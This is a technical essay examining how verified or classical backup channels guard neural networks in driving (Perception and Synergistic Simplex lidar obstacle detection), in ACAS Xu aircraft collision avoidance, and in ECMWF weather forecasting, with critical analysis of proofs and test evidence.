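Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks. One balances a pendulum upright. The pendulum's equations are simple enough to let the researchers calculate the positions and speeds from which the safe controller can still recover. The other is a small rover with a camera and a lidar. Equations that include every danger a rover may meet are hard to write, so the researchers instead limited its speed and how close it can get to obstacles. The distance limit is only useful if the distance is measured reliably, so a car needs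 a version of Simplex for perception as well as for control.

### Why missed obstacles

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose to target missed obstacles after surveying fatal crashes of cars under automated control. Four of the crashes had public investigation reports. One was the Tempe crash. In the other three, the software did not detect what was in the car's path: a truck in Florida in 2016, a roadside crash barrier in California in 2018, and a white semi-trailer in 2019.

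This is weak evidence for a general pattern. Bansal and colleagues left out more than a dozen other fatal crashes because they had no public report, though they think these look similar. The Tempe crash also fits the pattern poorly, because Uber's software tracked the woman until impact but failed to predict her path. Still, hitting a large object that the software never detected is a serious failure, and a narrow detector has the best chance of catching it.

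### Narrowing the task

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that a car can avoid obstacles without knowing what they are. It starts from a standard formula for reaching a destination while staying outside every obstacle. Staying outside each obstacle is the same as staying outside the combined area they cover, so the formula gives the same result without the boundaries and labels of individual obstacles.

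This is hard to dispute for stationary obstacles. But if obstacles move, the area they will occupy in two seconds depends on where they go, and a label helps to predict that. Bansal and colleagues accept that labels improve prediction and planning, but their system does without them by assuming the worst. It uses an obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration to calculate everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop. If the car's planned path enters that region, the system counts the obstacle as a collision risk.

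The task shrinks in other ways too:

- An obstacle's height matters only if the car might pass underneath, so the system can use a flat map seen from above.
- Anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle can be ignored, because a car that avoids the nearer one can't hit the hidden one.
- Placing an obstacle too close causes needless braking, but placing it too far away can cause a crash, so only the second error needs a strict limit.

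The detector represents each obstacle as a short line on the road that the car must not cross. The line passes through the obstacle's nearest point, at right angles to the line of sight. A system that has only these lines can't detect the state of a traffic light or follow a route.

### How the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, predates this project. It runs on data from a rotating lidar, which has a stack of lasers pointing at slightly different angles. The researchers used recordings from Waymo's cars, which have 64 lasers. In each direction, the lasers measure a column of points, starting with the lowest beam, which strikes the road closest to the car.

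The algorithm works up the column and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, set at 10° in the tests, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as part of an obstacle. Later steps group neighbouring points into separate objects.

Bansal and colleagues proved exactly when the slope test succeeds. On a level road, it always detects a vertical obstacle that at least two beams hit. If α is the slope from the last road point to the lowest obstacle point, the slope changes by α at that obstacle point and by 90° − α at the next one up. The two changes add up to 90°, so one of them must be at least 45°, which is far above the threshold.

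If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on α alone. Suppose the last road point is 28 metres away and the next beam hits a box at 30 metres, 20 centimetres above the road. The slope between the two points is 20 centimetres in 2 metres, or about 6°, so the algorithm mistakes the point on the box for road. With evenly spaced beams and a lidar mounted as high as Waymo's, the next beam up would be about 55 centimetres above the road at 30 metres. The algorithm would therefore miss a box 40 centimetres tall but would certainly detect one 60 centimetres tall.

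The beams spread out with distance, so the height that guarantees detection tends to increase. It does so unevenly, because an obstacle may happen to stand just where a beam strikes it or just where one passes over. To get a simple rule, Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line that is never below the uneven curve. An obstacle at distance *x* is sure to be found if its height *h* satisfies

*h* ≥ *kx* + *b*

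where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar, its mounting and the settings of the algorithm. The researchers extended the proof to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath (such as the body of a car), sloping roads and small errors in measured distance. For Waymo's lidar, the exact curves stay below half a metre out to its full range of 75 metres in all the cases they plotted.

The proof holds only under three conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal, which rules out thick fog and some very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For Waymo's lidar, that width is just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the main lidar can't be relied on for anything closer than 6.7 metres, and the car needs additional sensors lower down.

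The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The complete algorithm then filters out noise and groups the remaining points, and these later steps could in principle discard an obstacle that the slope test found.

### From detection distance to a speed limit

If the car can count on seeing an obstacle at a certain distance, it must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. Let *v* be its speed, *a* its braking deceleration, *L* the delay before it brakes and *D* the distance available for stopping. The car travels *vL* during the delay and *v*²/2*a* while braking. At the highest safe speed these add up to *D*:

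*vL* + *v*²/2*a* = *D*

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues work this out for a simulated car with a coarser lidar of 32 beams. The obstacle is 0.75 metres tall, like the back of a saloon car, the deceleration is 7.5 metres per second squared and the delay is 0.01 seconds. The resulting limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph. Working backwards, *D* must be about 21.1 metres:

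√(0.075² + 2 × 7.5 × 21.1) − 0.075 ≈ 17.7

The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. In the researchers' own measurements, obstacle detection took up to 0.038 seconds and the decision to override up to another 0.010. This makes little difference to the result, but other delays could matter more. The lidar has to complete a scan, and the brakes need time to reach full force. In the group's later simulations for *Synergistic Simplex*, the lidar supplied only two scans a second, so half a second could pass between them. The formula shows how much each assumption matters:

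| Change to the example | Highest safe speed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.7 m/s (40 mph) |
| Delay of 0.048 seconds | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 14.4 m/s (32 mph) |
| Half the deceleration, as on a slippery road | 12.5 m/s (28 mph) |
| Haze that cuts the lidar's range to 10 metres | 12.1 m/s (27 mph) |

The last row uses a rule of thumb from Bansal and colleagues that haze reduces a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog reduces it a hundredfold. In dense fog, the simulated lidar would have a range of one metre, which is too short to reach the road, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

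A better lidar raises the limit considerably. If Waymo's lidar can find every obstacle at least half a metre tall at 75 metres, the same formula allows about 33 metres per second, or 75 mph. Bansal and colleagues leave it to regulators to decide how small an obstacle the car may miss. That decision matters because a person lying on the road is well below 0.75 metres.

### When the detector overrules the network

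The arbiter compares the obstacles that the lidar algorithm finds with those that the network reports. It brakes if the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle that the network's list doesn't cover and that poses a risk of collision. Otherwise the network's driving software keeps control. The arbiter also keeps the car below the speed limit.

This rule avoids many of the conflicts that a weak second channel would normally cause, because the two channels can disagree about labels, predictions and routes without affecting the car. But the guard catches only one kind of failure, a missed obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the car brakes. Once the network detects it, the arbiter releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse crash and the arbiter cannot assess that.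 Under the same rule, the arbiter would probably have done nothing in Tempe, where the software had detected the woman.

### Tests on recorded and simulated driving

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes picked at random from Waymo's public recordings, in which people had already labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. An obstacle counted as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of its line on the road and did not overestimate its distance by more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

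| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Not too close for the main lidar | 93,030 |
| Also posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Detected, by automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Left for manual review | 163 |

The researchers inspected the remaining 163 by eye. In 153 cases they decided the label was wrong, because the box drawn around the obstacle was too large or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the algorithm had found the vehicle but split it into two objects, so no missed obstacles remained.

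The result is good, but weaker than 7,565 successes would suggest. The researchers reviewed the doubtful cases themselves, knowing which answer would favour their algorithm. The count also includes the same objects many times, and all ten split detections were of one vehicle in consecutive frames. 7,565 independent obstacles without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the algorithm misses fewer than one in 2,500. Sixteen independent scenes without a miss show only that fewer than about one scene in six contains a miss. Much of the evidence for the algorithm therefore comes from the proof, and the recordings mainly confirm that the proof's conditions hold on ordinary roads in good weather.

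The simulations tested the whole system, with Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, as the main channel. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and at one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres, behind a vehicle in its path. The researchers ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first configuration, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the first moment, the best any emergency brake could do. In the third, the researchers deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output, so only the lidar algorithm could detect it.

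Below the calculated limit of 17.71 metres per second, the system with deleted obstacles had the same outcomes as the car that braked immediately. Some collisions were unavoidable in both cases. For example, a car at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, so it can't avoid an obstacle that starts 10 metres away. Above the limit, the system had more collisions than the car that braked immediately, as the theory predicts. (In about 0.3% of runs, all at 35 or 40 metres per second, the car became unstable and left the road, and the researchers excluded these.)

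These runs show that the arbiter and the brakes work as designed when the network misses an obstacle and the lidar algorithm detects it. The researchers created the failures by deleting obstacles, so the runs can't show how often the lidar algorithm detects obstacles that a real network misses. That rate is the system's coverage for missed obstacles. The proof implies that the rate is 100% under the stated conditions, but a network may fail most often outside them, for instance in fog.

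The safety software also detects obstacles quickly, taking 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the corresponding step in Apollo.

### Moving traffic and false alarms

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles, and also to obstacles moving away, because they leave the car more room. This makes it useful on a motorway, where a barrier separates the car from oncoming traffic. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that cuts in a few metres ahead. The system will still brake in such cases, but nobody has proved that the car will stop in time.

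Much of the danger in traffic comes from things that move. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) tested TransFuser++, a driving network that the Illinois group later used. They ran it in dense simulated traffic and compared it with the rule-based program that had generated its training data. That program could read every road user's position directly from the simulator. The network nearly matched it in most respects, but hit other vehicles 0.83 times per kilometre, against 0.21 for the program. The lanes in that simulation contained no fixed obstacles, so the collisions were with traffic, which the guarantee covers only when it is standing still or moving away.

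False alarms are the other large gap. The Waymo test counted only misses, so it doesn't show how often the algorithm would have braked unnecessarily. The proof doesn't settle this either, because it leaves out the steps that remove false detections. *HALO* (2025) describes a safety system for a driverless racing car that, like the Illinois design, runs lidar clustering beside a neural network. The paper treats phantom obstacles as a main safety concern, along with missed ones, because a car may behave erratically as it tries to avoid a phantom.

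Bansal and colleagues ran one comparison without injected faults, in which the car passed an obstacle in the next lane. The safety system added some braking but had little effect on the car's speed. But the car started at only 1 metre per second, and a single run is little evidence of how the system would behave over thousands of miles. The system also can only brake, so it can't steer around a doubtful obstacle.

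### Adding lane information from the network

A system without lane information will sometimes brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex*, the group's 2026 successor to Perception Simplex, reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the safety software use the network's lane detection. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles further to the side.

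Safety engineers normally forbid this, because a learned output that nobody can verify now influences the component that is supposed to be verified. The researchers' defence rests on a diagram of the software, in which arrows show how a fault in one function can spread to another. They divide the network's functions by their relation to its obstacle detector:

- A function is *upstream* if its output feeds the obstacle detector. The safety software may not use it, because one fault could then make the network miss an obstacle and also mislead the component that should catch the miss.
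- A function is *downstream* if it depends on the obstacle detector's output. The researchers exclude these functions too, because using them would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.
- A function is *independent* if no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. The safety software may use it.

They classify lane detection as independent and prove that the original guarantee still holds. If the network misses an obstacle but detects the lane correctly, the car stops anyway.

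### What happens if the lanes are wrong

The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that lane detection is correct. The researchers compare this with the usual assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, so correct lane detection is necessary with or without the new link.

The comparison with brakes is misleading in one respect, because Perception Simplex also depends on the brakes but not on lane detection. If lane detection fails, Perception Simplex still brakes for a missed obstacle, while Synergistic Simplex may place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

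The paper's own formulas show the difference. Suppose that the network has missed an obstacle and also has the lanes wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the lane error causes a dangerous outcome directly, *q* the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and *s* the probability that the lane error misleads the safety software. The last column uses invented values of *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5:

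| Design | Probability of a dangerous outcome | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | *p* + *q* − *pq* | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | *p* | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *p* + *qs* − *pqs* | 0.51 |

*Synergistic Simplex* describes the added risk as marginal, which is true if *s* is small. But if every lane error misleads the safety software, *s* is 1 and the protection against missed obstacles is gone.

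How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together, and the choice of network is unfortunate in that respect. The researchers used TransFuser++ and state that its lane detection is independent of its obstacle detection. Neither output feeds the other, but both come from the same encoder, the part of the network that turns camera and lidar data into an internal description of the scene. According to Jaeger and colleagues, developers train this encoder on all the perception tasks together. One output is a top-down map that gives each spot one of 11 labels, including lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians. If the encoder misinterprets part of the scene, the network could easily get both the lanes and the obstacles there wrong.

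The encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector, so the researchers' own rule bars the safety software from using the encoder's output directly. But lane detection also depends on the encoder, so an encoder error can still reach the safety software through the lane estimate, which the rule is meant to prevent. The obstacle detector and the safety software could therefore fail together far more often than their separate error rates suggest. A good map or a separately trained lane detector with its own camera would be a better choice, though neither would make the errors fully independent.

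Lane changes could cause trouble even if the lanes are correct. A car about to change lanes can hit an obstacle in the next lane, so the rule for adjacent lanes is safe only if it accounts for the planned path. The driving network also has known weaknesses in lane changes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that a later version of TransFuser++ often moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks and then stayed there once the traffic cones were out of view.

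### What the cooperation gains

The researchers tested the lane link in a simulator, with no other traffic and in clear daylight. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each of two situations:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in a nearby lane: routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
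| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane link only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety designs stopped the car every time, so it never finished the route. When the obstacle was in a nearby lane, Perception Simplex stopped the car needlessly in nine of ten runs, and the lane link reduced this to three. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety design, compared with 10.5 seconds with the network alone.

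An improvement from one successful run in ten to seven is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and all ten runs were variations on one short scene. No run included a lane error, so the experiment measured the benefit of the lane link but not any reduction in safety it may cause. The experiment gives some idea of the false-alarm problem that the earlier tests left open, since a detector that stops the car for nine out of ten obstacles beside its lane would be unusable in a city.

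The safety software can also send information back to the driving software. When it rejects a planned manoeuvre, it passes on the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the same check, and brakes if it doesn't. This feedback doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verified check still comes last, however bad the new plan is.

TransFuser++ can't accept such corrections, so the researchers tested them with a separate planner in another simulator. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%), because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. In the first simulator, no car with a safety system had got past an obstacle in its lane. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the simulators and planners were different. The researchers have also not yet tested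 both directions together in one vehicle. But the second direction has the better safety case, because it gives the capable channel information it had missed without making the simple channel rely on anything from the capable one.

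## Aircraft collision avoidance with lookup tables behind a neural network

The lidar algorithm has proven detection limits, but it covers only part of what the driving network does. In aircraft collision avoidance, a classical method performs the whole task. Engineers turned to neural networks only because the method's lookup tables take up too much memory, so the classical method, which serves as the second channel, existed before the network.

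ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to continue or to turn away from an intruder. An early version passed a flight test on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), a European industry standard, describes the ACAS Xu algorithms.

### What the tables contain

The designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations (states), the actions available in each, and the probability of every state that might come next. According to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, a near collision has a large negative score, and an advisory has a small negative score to discourage needless alerts. Dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from the possible outcomes, calculates the expected score of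 each action in each state.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the resulting table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven variables define a state: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

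The table has 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes per number, it takes up 2.4 GB, even after the designers thinned it out from hundreds of gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB. Modern memory chips hold far more, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

### Training networks to imitate the table

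Julian and colleagues trained a neural network on every point in the table. The best and second-best advisories often have almost equal scores, so a tiny error can reverse their order. They therefore penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. The network reproduced 90% to 94% of the table's turning advisories with this penalty, up from 72% to 74% with an ordinary one.

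The finished network took up 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of grid points. Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees, a simpler kind of learned model, which were wrong at more than 6% of points even at 100 MB. But the network was 50 times slower than the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Together these are about as large as the single network, and they run slightly faster than the table.

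The researchers then simulated 10 million encounters with imperfect sensors:

| | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters in which the advised turn changed direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 147.2 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 184.6 | 4.75% |
| With one penalty calculated separately | 156.4 | 4.35% |
| Also trained on adjusted advisories | 145.1 | 3.14% |

The first version of the networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was an abrupt penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The networks smoothed out this sudden change, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a short geometric formula to add it back afterwards. They also found that the working system adjusts the table's scores before it chooses an advisory, and retrained the networks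 to match the adjusted choices.

The final networks were about as safe as the table (the difference between 147.2 and 145.1 may well be due to chance). They did better in some encounters because their outputs vary smoothly, while the table's jump from one grid point to the next. In one encounter, the network raised the alarm seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision.

### What early verification proved and what it missed

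For most AI systems, nobody has the right answer to every possible input. Here the table gives a trusted answer at each of its 120 million grid points, so a computer can check the networks against all of them before the aircraft flies. This check doesn't cover the inputs between grid points, and there are far too many of those to test one by one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove properties of the networks over whole ranges of inputs. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which units pass on their values reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture. It searches for an input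 that violates the property. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing. If the search ends without finding such an input, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including that the networks don't order unnecessary turns. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. The networks have since become a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 checks on them, with a time limit of about two minutes each.

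*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate one property, that they must never rank "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is distant and slow. A violation means an unnecessary turn rather than a collision. *DeepSafe* (2017) found small input changes that altered one network's advisory, though experts on the system considered these unimportant borderline cases.

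*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports a more serious result. The ten properties concern single advisories, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran started from every possible near collision and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether the aircraft could have got there from outside the system's range. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The networks still allowed collisions. They could prove a version with rounded inputs safe only under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

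### Keeping the table where the network fails

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues argued that proving ten properties is not enough for certification. They proposed treating the table as the specification, proving region by region that the network agrees with it, and keeping the relevant parts of the table wherever the proof fails. They belonged to the French working group that had contributed to Delseny and colleagues' white paper.

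The table's grid lines divide the input space into boxes. There are about 36.8 million boxes when distance, direction, heading and both speeds vary. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the two speeds and considering only aircraft at the same altitude. Each remaining box covers a range of distances, directions and headings, with a grid point at each of its eight corners.

Each box has a list of the advisories that the table gives at its corners. The box passes if every advisory the network can produce in it is on that list. A fast tool called DeepPoly checks each box first. It calculates a set of outputs that is certain to include all the real ones but may include others. If this set contains only permitted advisories, the box passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and Reluplex or a similar exact tool checks the box. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network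 design, and the exact tools took between 48 and 63 hours for the remaining boxes.

In flight, a short program checks whether the current situation lies in one of the failed boxes. If it does, the system takes the advisory from the stored part of the table. Otherwise, it uses the network's. The program never has to choose between conflicting answers, because the conflicts were found before flight. If the proof fails for a box in which the network would have been right, the false alarm is harmless, because the system gives the table's answer there and uses only a few more bytes of memory.

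The test allows the network to disagree with the table in some places. In the 87% of boxes where all the corners have the same advisory, the network must give that advisory throughout the box. In the others, it may give any of the corners' advisories anywhere in the box. If some corners have "strong left" and others "strong right", either turn passes, even next to a corner where the table gives the opposite.

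Published figures vary for the share of boxes left to the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the stored parts at 162 kB for one network design and 39 kB for another. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes. The text of the 2021 paper gives about 4 kB for each of its two preferred designs, or less than 0.1%.

The networks take up much more space than the stored boxes. Christensen and colleagues report sizes of 122 MB and 218 MB, 33 and 18 times smaller than the full set of tables, which takes up about 4 GB. The true saving may be larger, because the 122 MB design has the same layers as Katz and colleagues' networks, and all 45 of those fit into less than 3 MB. The stored boxes cover only one pair of speeds. If 2.2% of all 36.8 million boxes failed, storing the failed ones at 40 bytes each would take about 33 MB,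 still much less than the tables.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) wrote a structured safety argument for the design, of the kind regulators expect. They based it on a draft industry standard and warned that parts of the argument might have to change when the standard was final.

### The 2026 version

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first open-source implementation of this hybrid design in 2026. They used two simplified public systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong, instead of proving anything about boxes of inputs. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, so the networks receive only inputs that the researchers have checked.

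The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison. It shows how much memory a plain list of every advisory would need, at one byte per grid point:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
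| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories (calculated) | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS Xu tables take up, and report that HCAS is almost a thousand times smaller. But HCAS and VCAS have far fewer grid points than ACAS Xu. For these simplified systems, the plain list is smaller than either hybrid. A more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the VCAS hybrid to an estimated 20 MiB (a MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte), but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the VCAS list to about 17 MiB.

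The researchers caution that the sizes they report are not estimates for a certified system. A full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network instead of 53,792. If each network were wrong on the same share of states, 0.35%, it would have about 4 million exceptions. Even at 13 bytes each, the exceptions for 40 networks would take up about 2.2 GB, eliminating most of the saving.

Rounding also introduces error. HCAS divides the intruder's direction into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that puts the intruder about 3,100 feet to the side of its real position. The system gives the table's advisory for the rounded position, which may not be the best one for the real position. Damour and colleagues' boxes avoid this problem because their proof covers the space between grid points.

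The exhaustive check is attractive for certification, though, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning asks for evidence of how a model will perform on inputs outside its training data. Christensen and colleagues can answer that there are no such inputs. The agency proposed a new version of the guidance in June 2026, which was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote.

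### Faults that agreement cannot reveal

A hybrid that always agrees with the table is only as safe as the table. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the table allowed 147 near collisions per million encounters. An earlier version often declared an encounter over too soon and then had to raise the alarm again. The researchers corrected the scores, but a network that matched the old table perfectly would have copied the fault, and a proof that the two agreed would not have revealed it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* compared a table of vertical advisories with safe regions calculated from the physics of flight. It proved parts of the table safe but also found counterexamples.

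Forcing the network to agree with the table also removes any improvements the network makes over it. If the network correctly raises the alarm seven seconds earlier than the table, the hybrid design treats this as an error and overrides it.

Comparing the network with the laws of motion instead of a table avoids both problems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) presents a general method for proving that a network-controlled system stays safe for an unlimited time. The method requires a mathematical model of everything the network controls, which is available for two aircraft but much harder to write for a city street.

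Another gap concerns the scores. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several possible positions of the intruder and adds up the weighted scores. The hybrid proof covers only which advisory comes first at a single position. Suppose that two positions are equally likely and that a higher score is better:

| | Left turn | Right turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table, first position | 10 | 0 |
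| Table, second position | 0 | 5 |
| Network, first position | 2 | 0 |
| Network, second position | 0 | 5 |

The network and the table give the same advisory at both positions, left at the first and right at the second. But adding the scores from the two positions gives 10 for left and 5 for right with the table, and 2 for left and 5 for right with the network. Christensen and colleagues' networks learn only which advisory is best, so they have no scores to add.

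The table also doesn't protect against faults outside the network. Both channels receive the same measurements, so if the sensors place the intruder a mile from where it is, both base their advisories on the wrong position.

### Why the method does not extend to camera images

The method needs inputs with few dimensions and a reference answer for each input. Collision avoidance has both, which is why Pagetti (2022), who worked on the 2021 design, calls it the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)" in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*. Pagetti means that the network only stands in for a function whose correct values are already known.

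A camera image has too many possible forms to check one by one. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a real image has millions of pixels in colour. Verification tools can check ranges of inputs instead of single images, but they still need the right output for each range, and no table lists which images contain a pedestrian. Cofer (2023) notes in a presentation on machine learning in aviation that perception is where neural networks are strongest and also hardest to verify.

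The French working group faced this difficulty in its other main case, a network that reads railway signals from camera images. The group had no table to compare the network with, so it turned to the quality of the training data and to statistical guarantees. These guarantees limit how often the network is wrong on average, but they can't identify which images it will get wrong.

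## Weather forecasts from learned and physics-based models

Forecasters can't know the correct forecast in advance, but within days they can measure each forecast's accuracy against the observed weather. Learned and physics-based systems now forecast the same quantities for the whole globe with similar accuracy, so weather services can run a complete system of each kind side by side and compare them every day.

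### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, weather stations, aircraft and balloons leave large gaps, so the software combines their measurements with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. This step is called data assimilation, and its result is called the analysis. The model then divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature and moisture in each box change over a short time. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the required day. Small errors in the analysis grow, so weather services also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 10 of 50 runs produce a storm, the estimated chance is 20%.

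A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network that takes an analysis as input and outputs the weather six hours later. That output becomes the input for the next step. Developers usually train the network on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that data assimilation produces from old observations. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that a trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. A physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

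### AIFS beside IFS

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs both learned and physics-based models. Its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is widely considered the best of its kind. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF put a learned model, AIFS Single, into operation alongside IFS, and on 1 July it added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS.

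*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the learned systems' errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based IFS. Their rain forecasts are about 10% better, which gives an extra half day to a day of warning. But AIFS ENS, the learned ensemble, does worse than IFS high in the atmosphere.

ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, and AIFS now also forecasts waves and snow cover. The same day, ECMWF stopped running four learned models from other developers (Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather). In December it announced AIFS-SUBS, an experimental learned model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

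The two systems have some different weaknesses. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than IFS, but it makes the storms too weak, so a forecaster could take a cyclone's track from AIFS and its strength from IFS. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* also lists overly smooth forecasts, occasional rain without cloud, and traces of rain over the Sahara. IFS has more trouble than AIFS with temperatures near the ground in calm winter weather. AIFS probably takes too much from IFS for their weaknesses to complement each other everywhere as they do for cyclones, which might give their errors the negative covariance that makes a pair better than independent.

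### What AIFS takes from IFS

ECMWF trains AIFS ENS first on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a reanalysis it made with an older version of IFS, and then on more recent IFS analyses. Every AIFS forecast also starts from an IFS analysis. If that analysis puts a developing storm in the wrong place, both systems start with the same error, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. AIFS can stand in for IFS only if the failure comes after the analysis is complete, because without data assimilation it would have nothing to start from.

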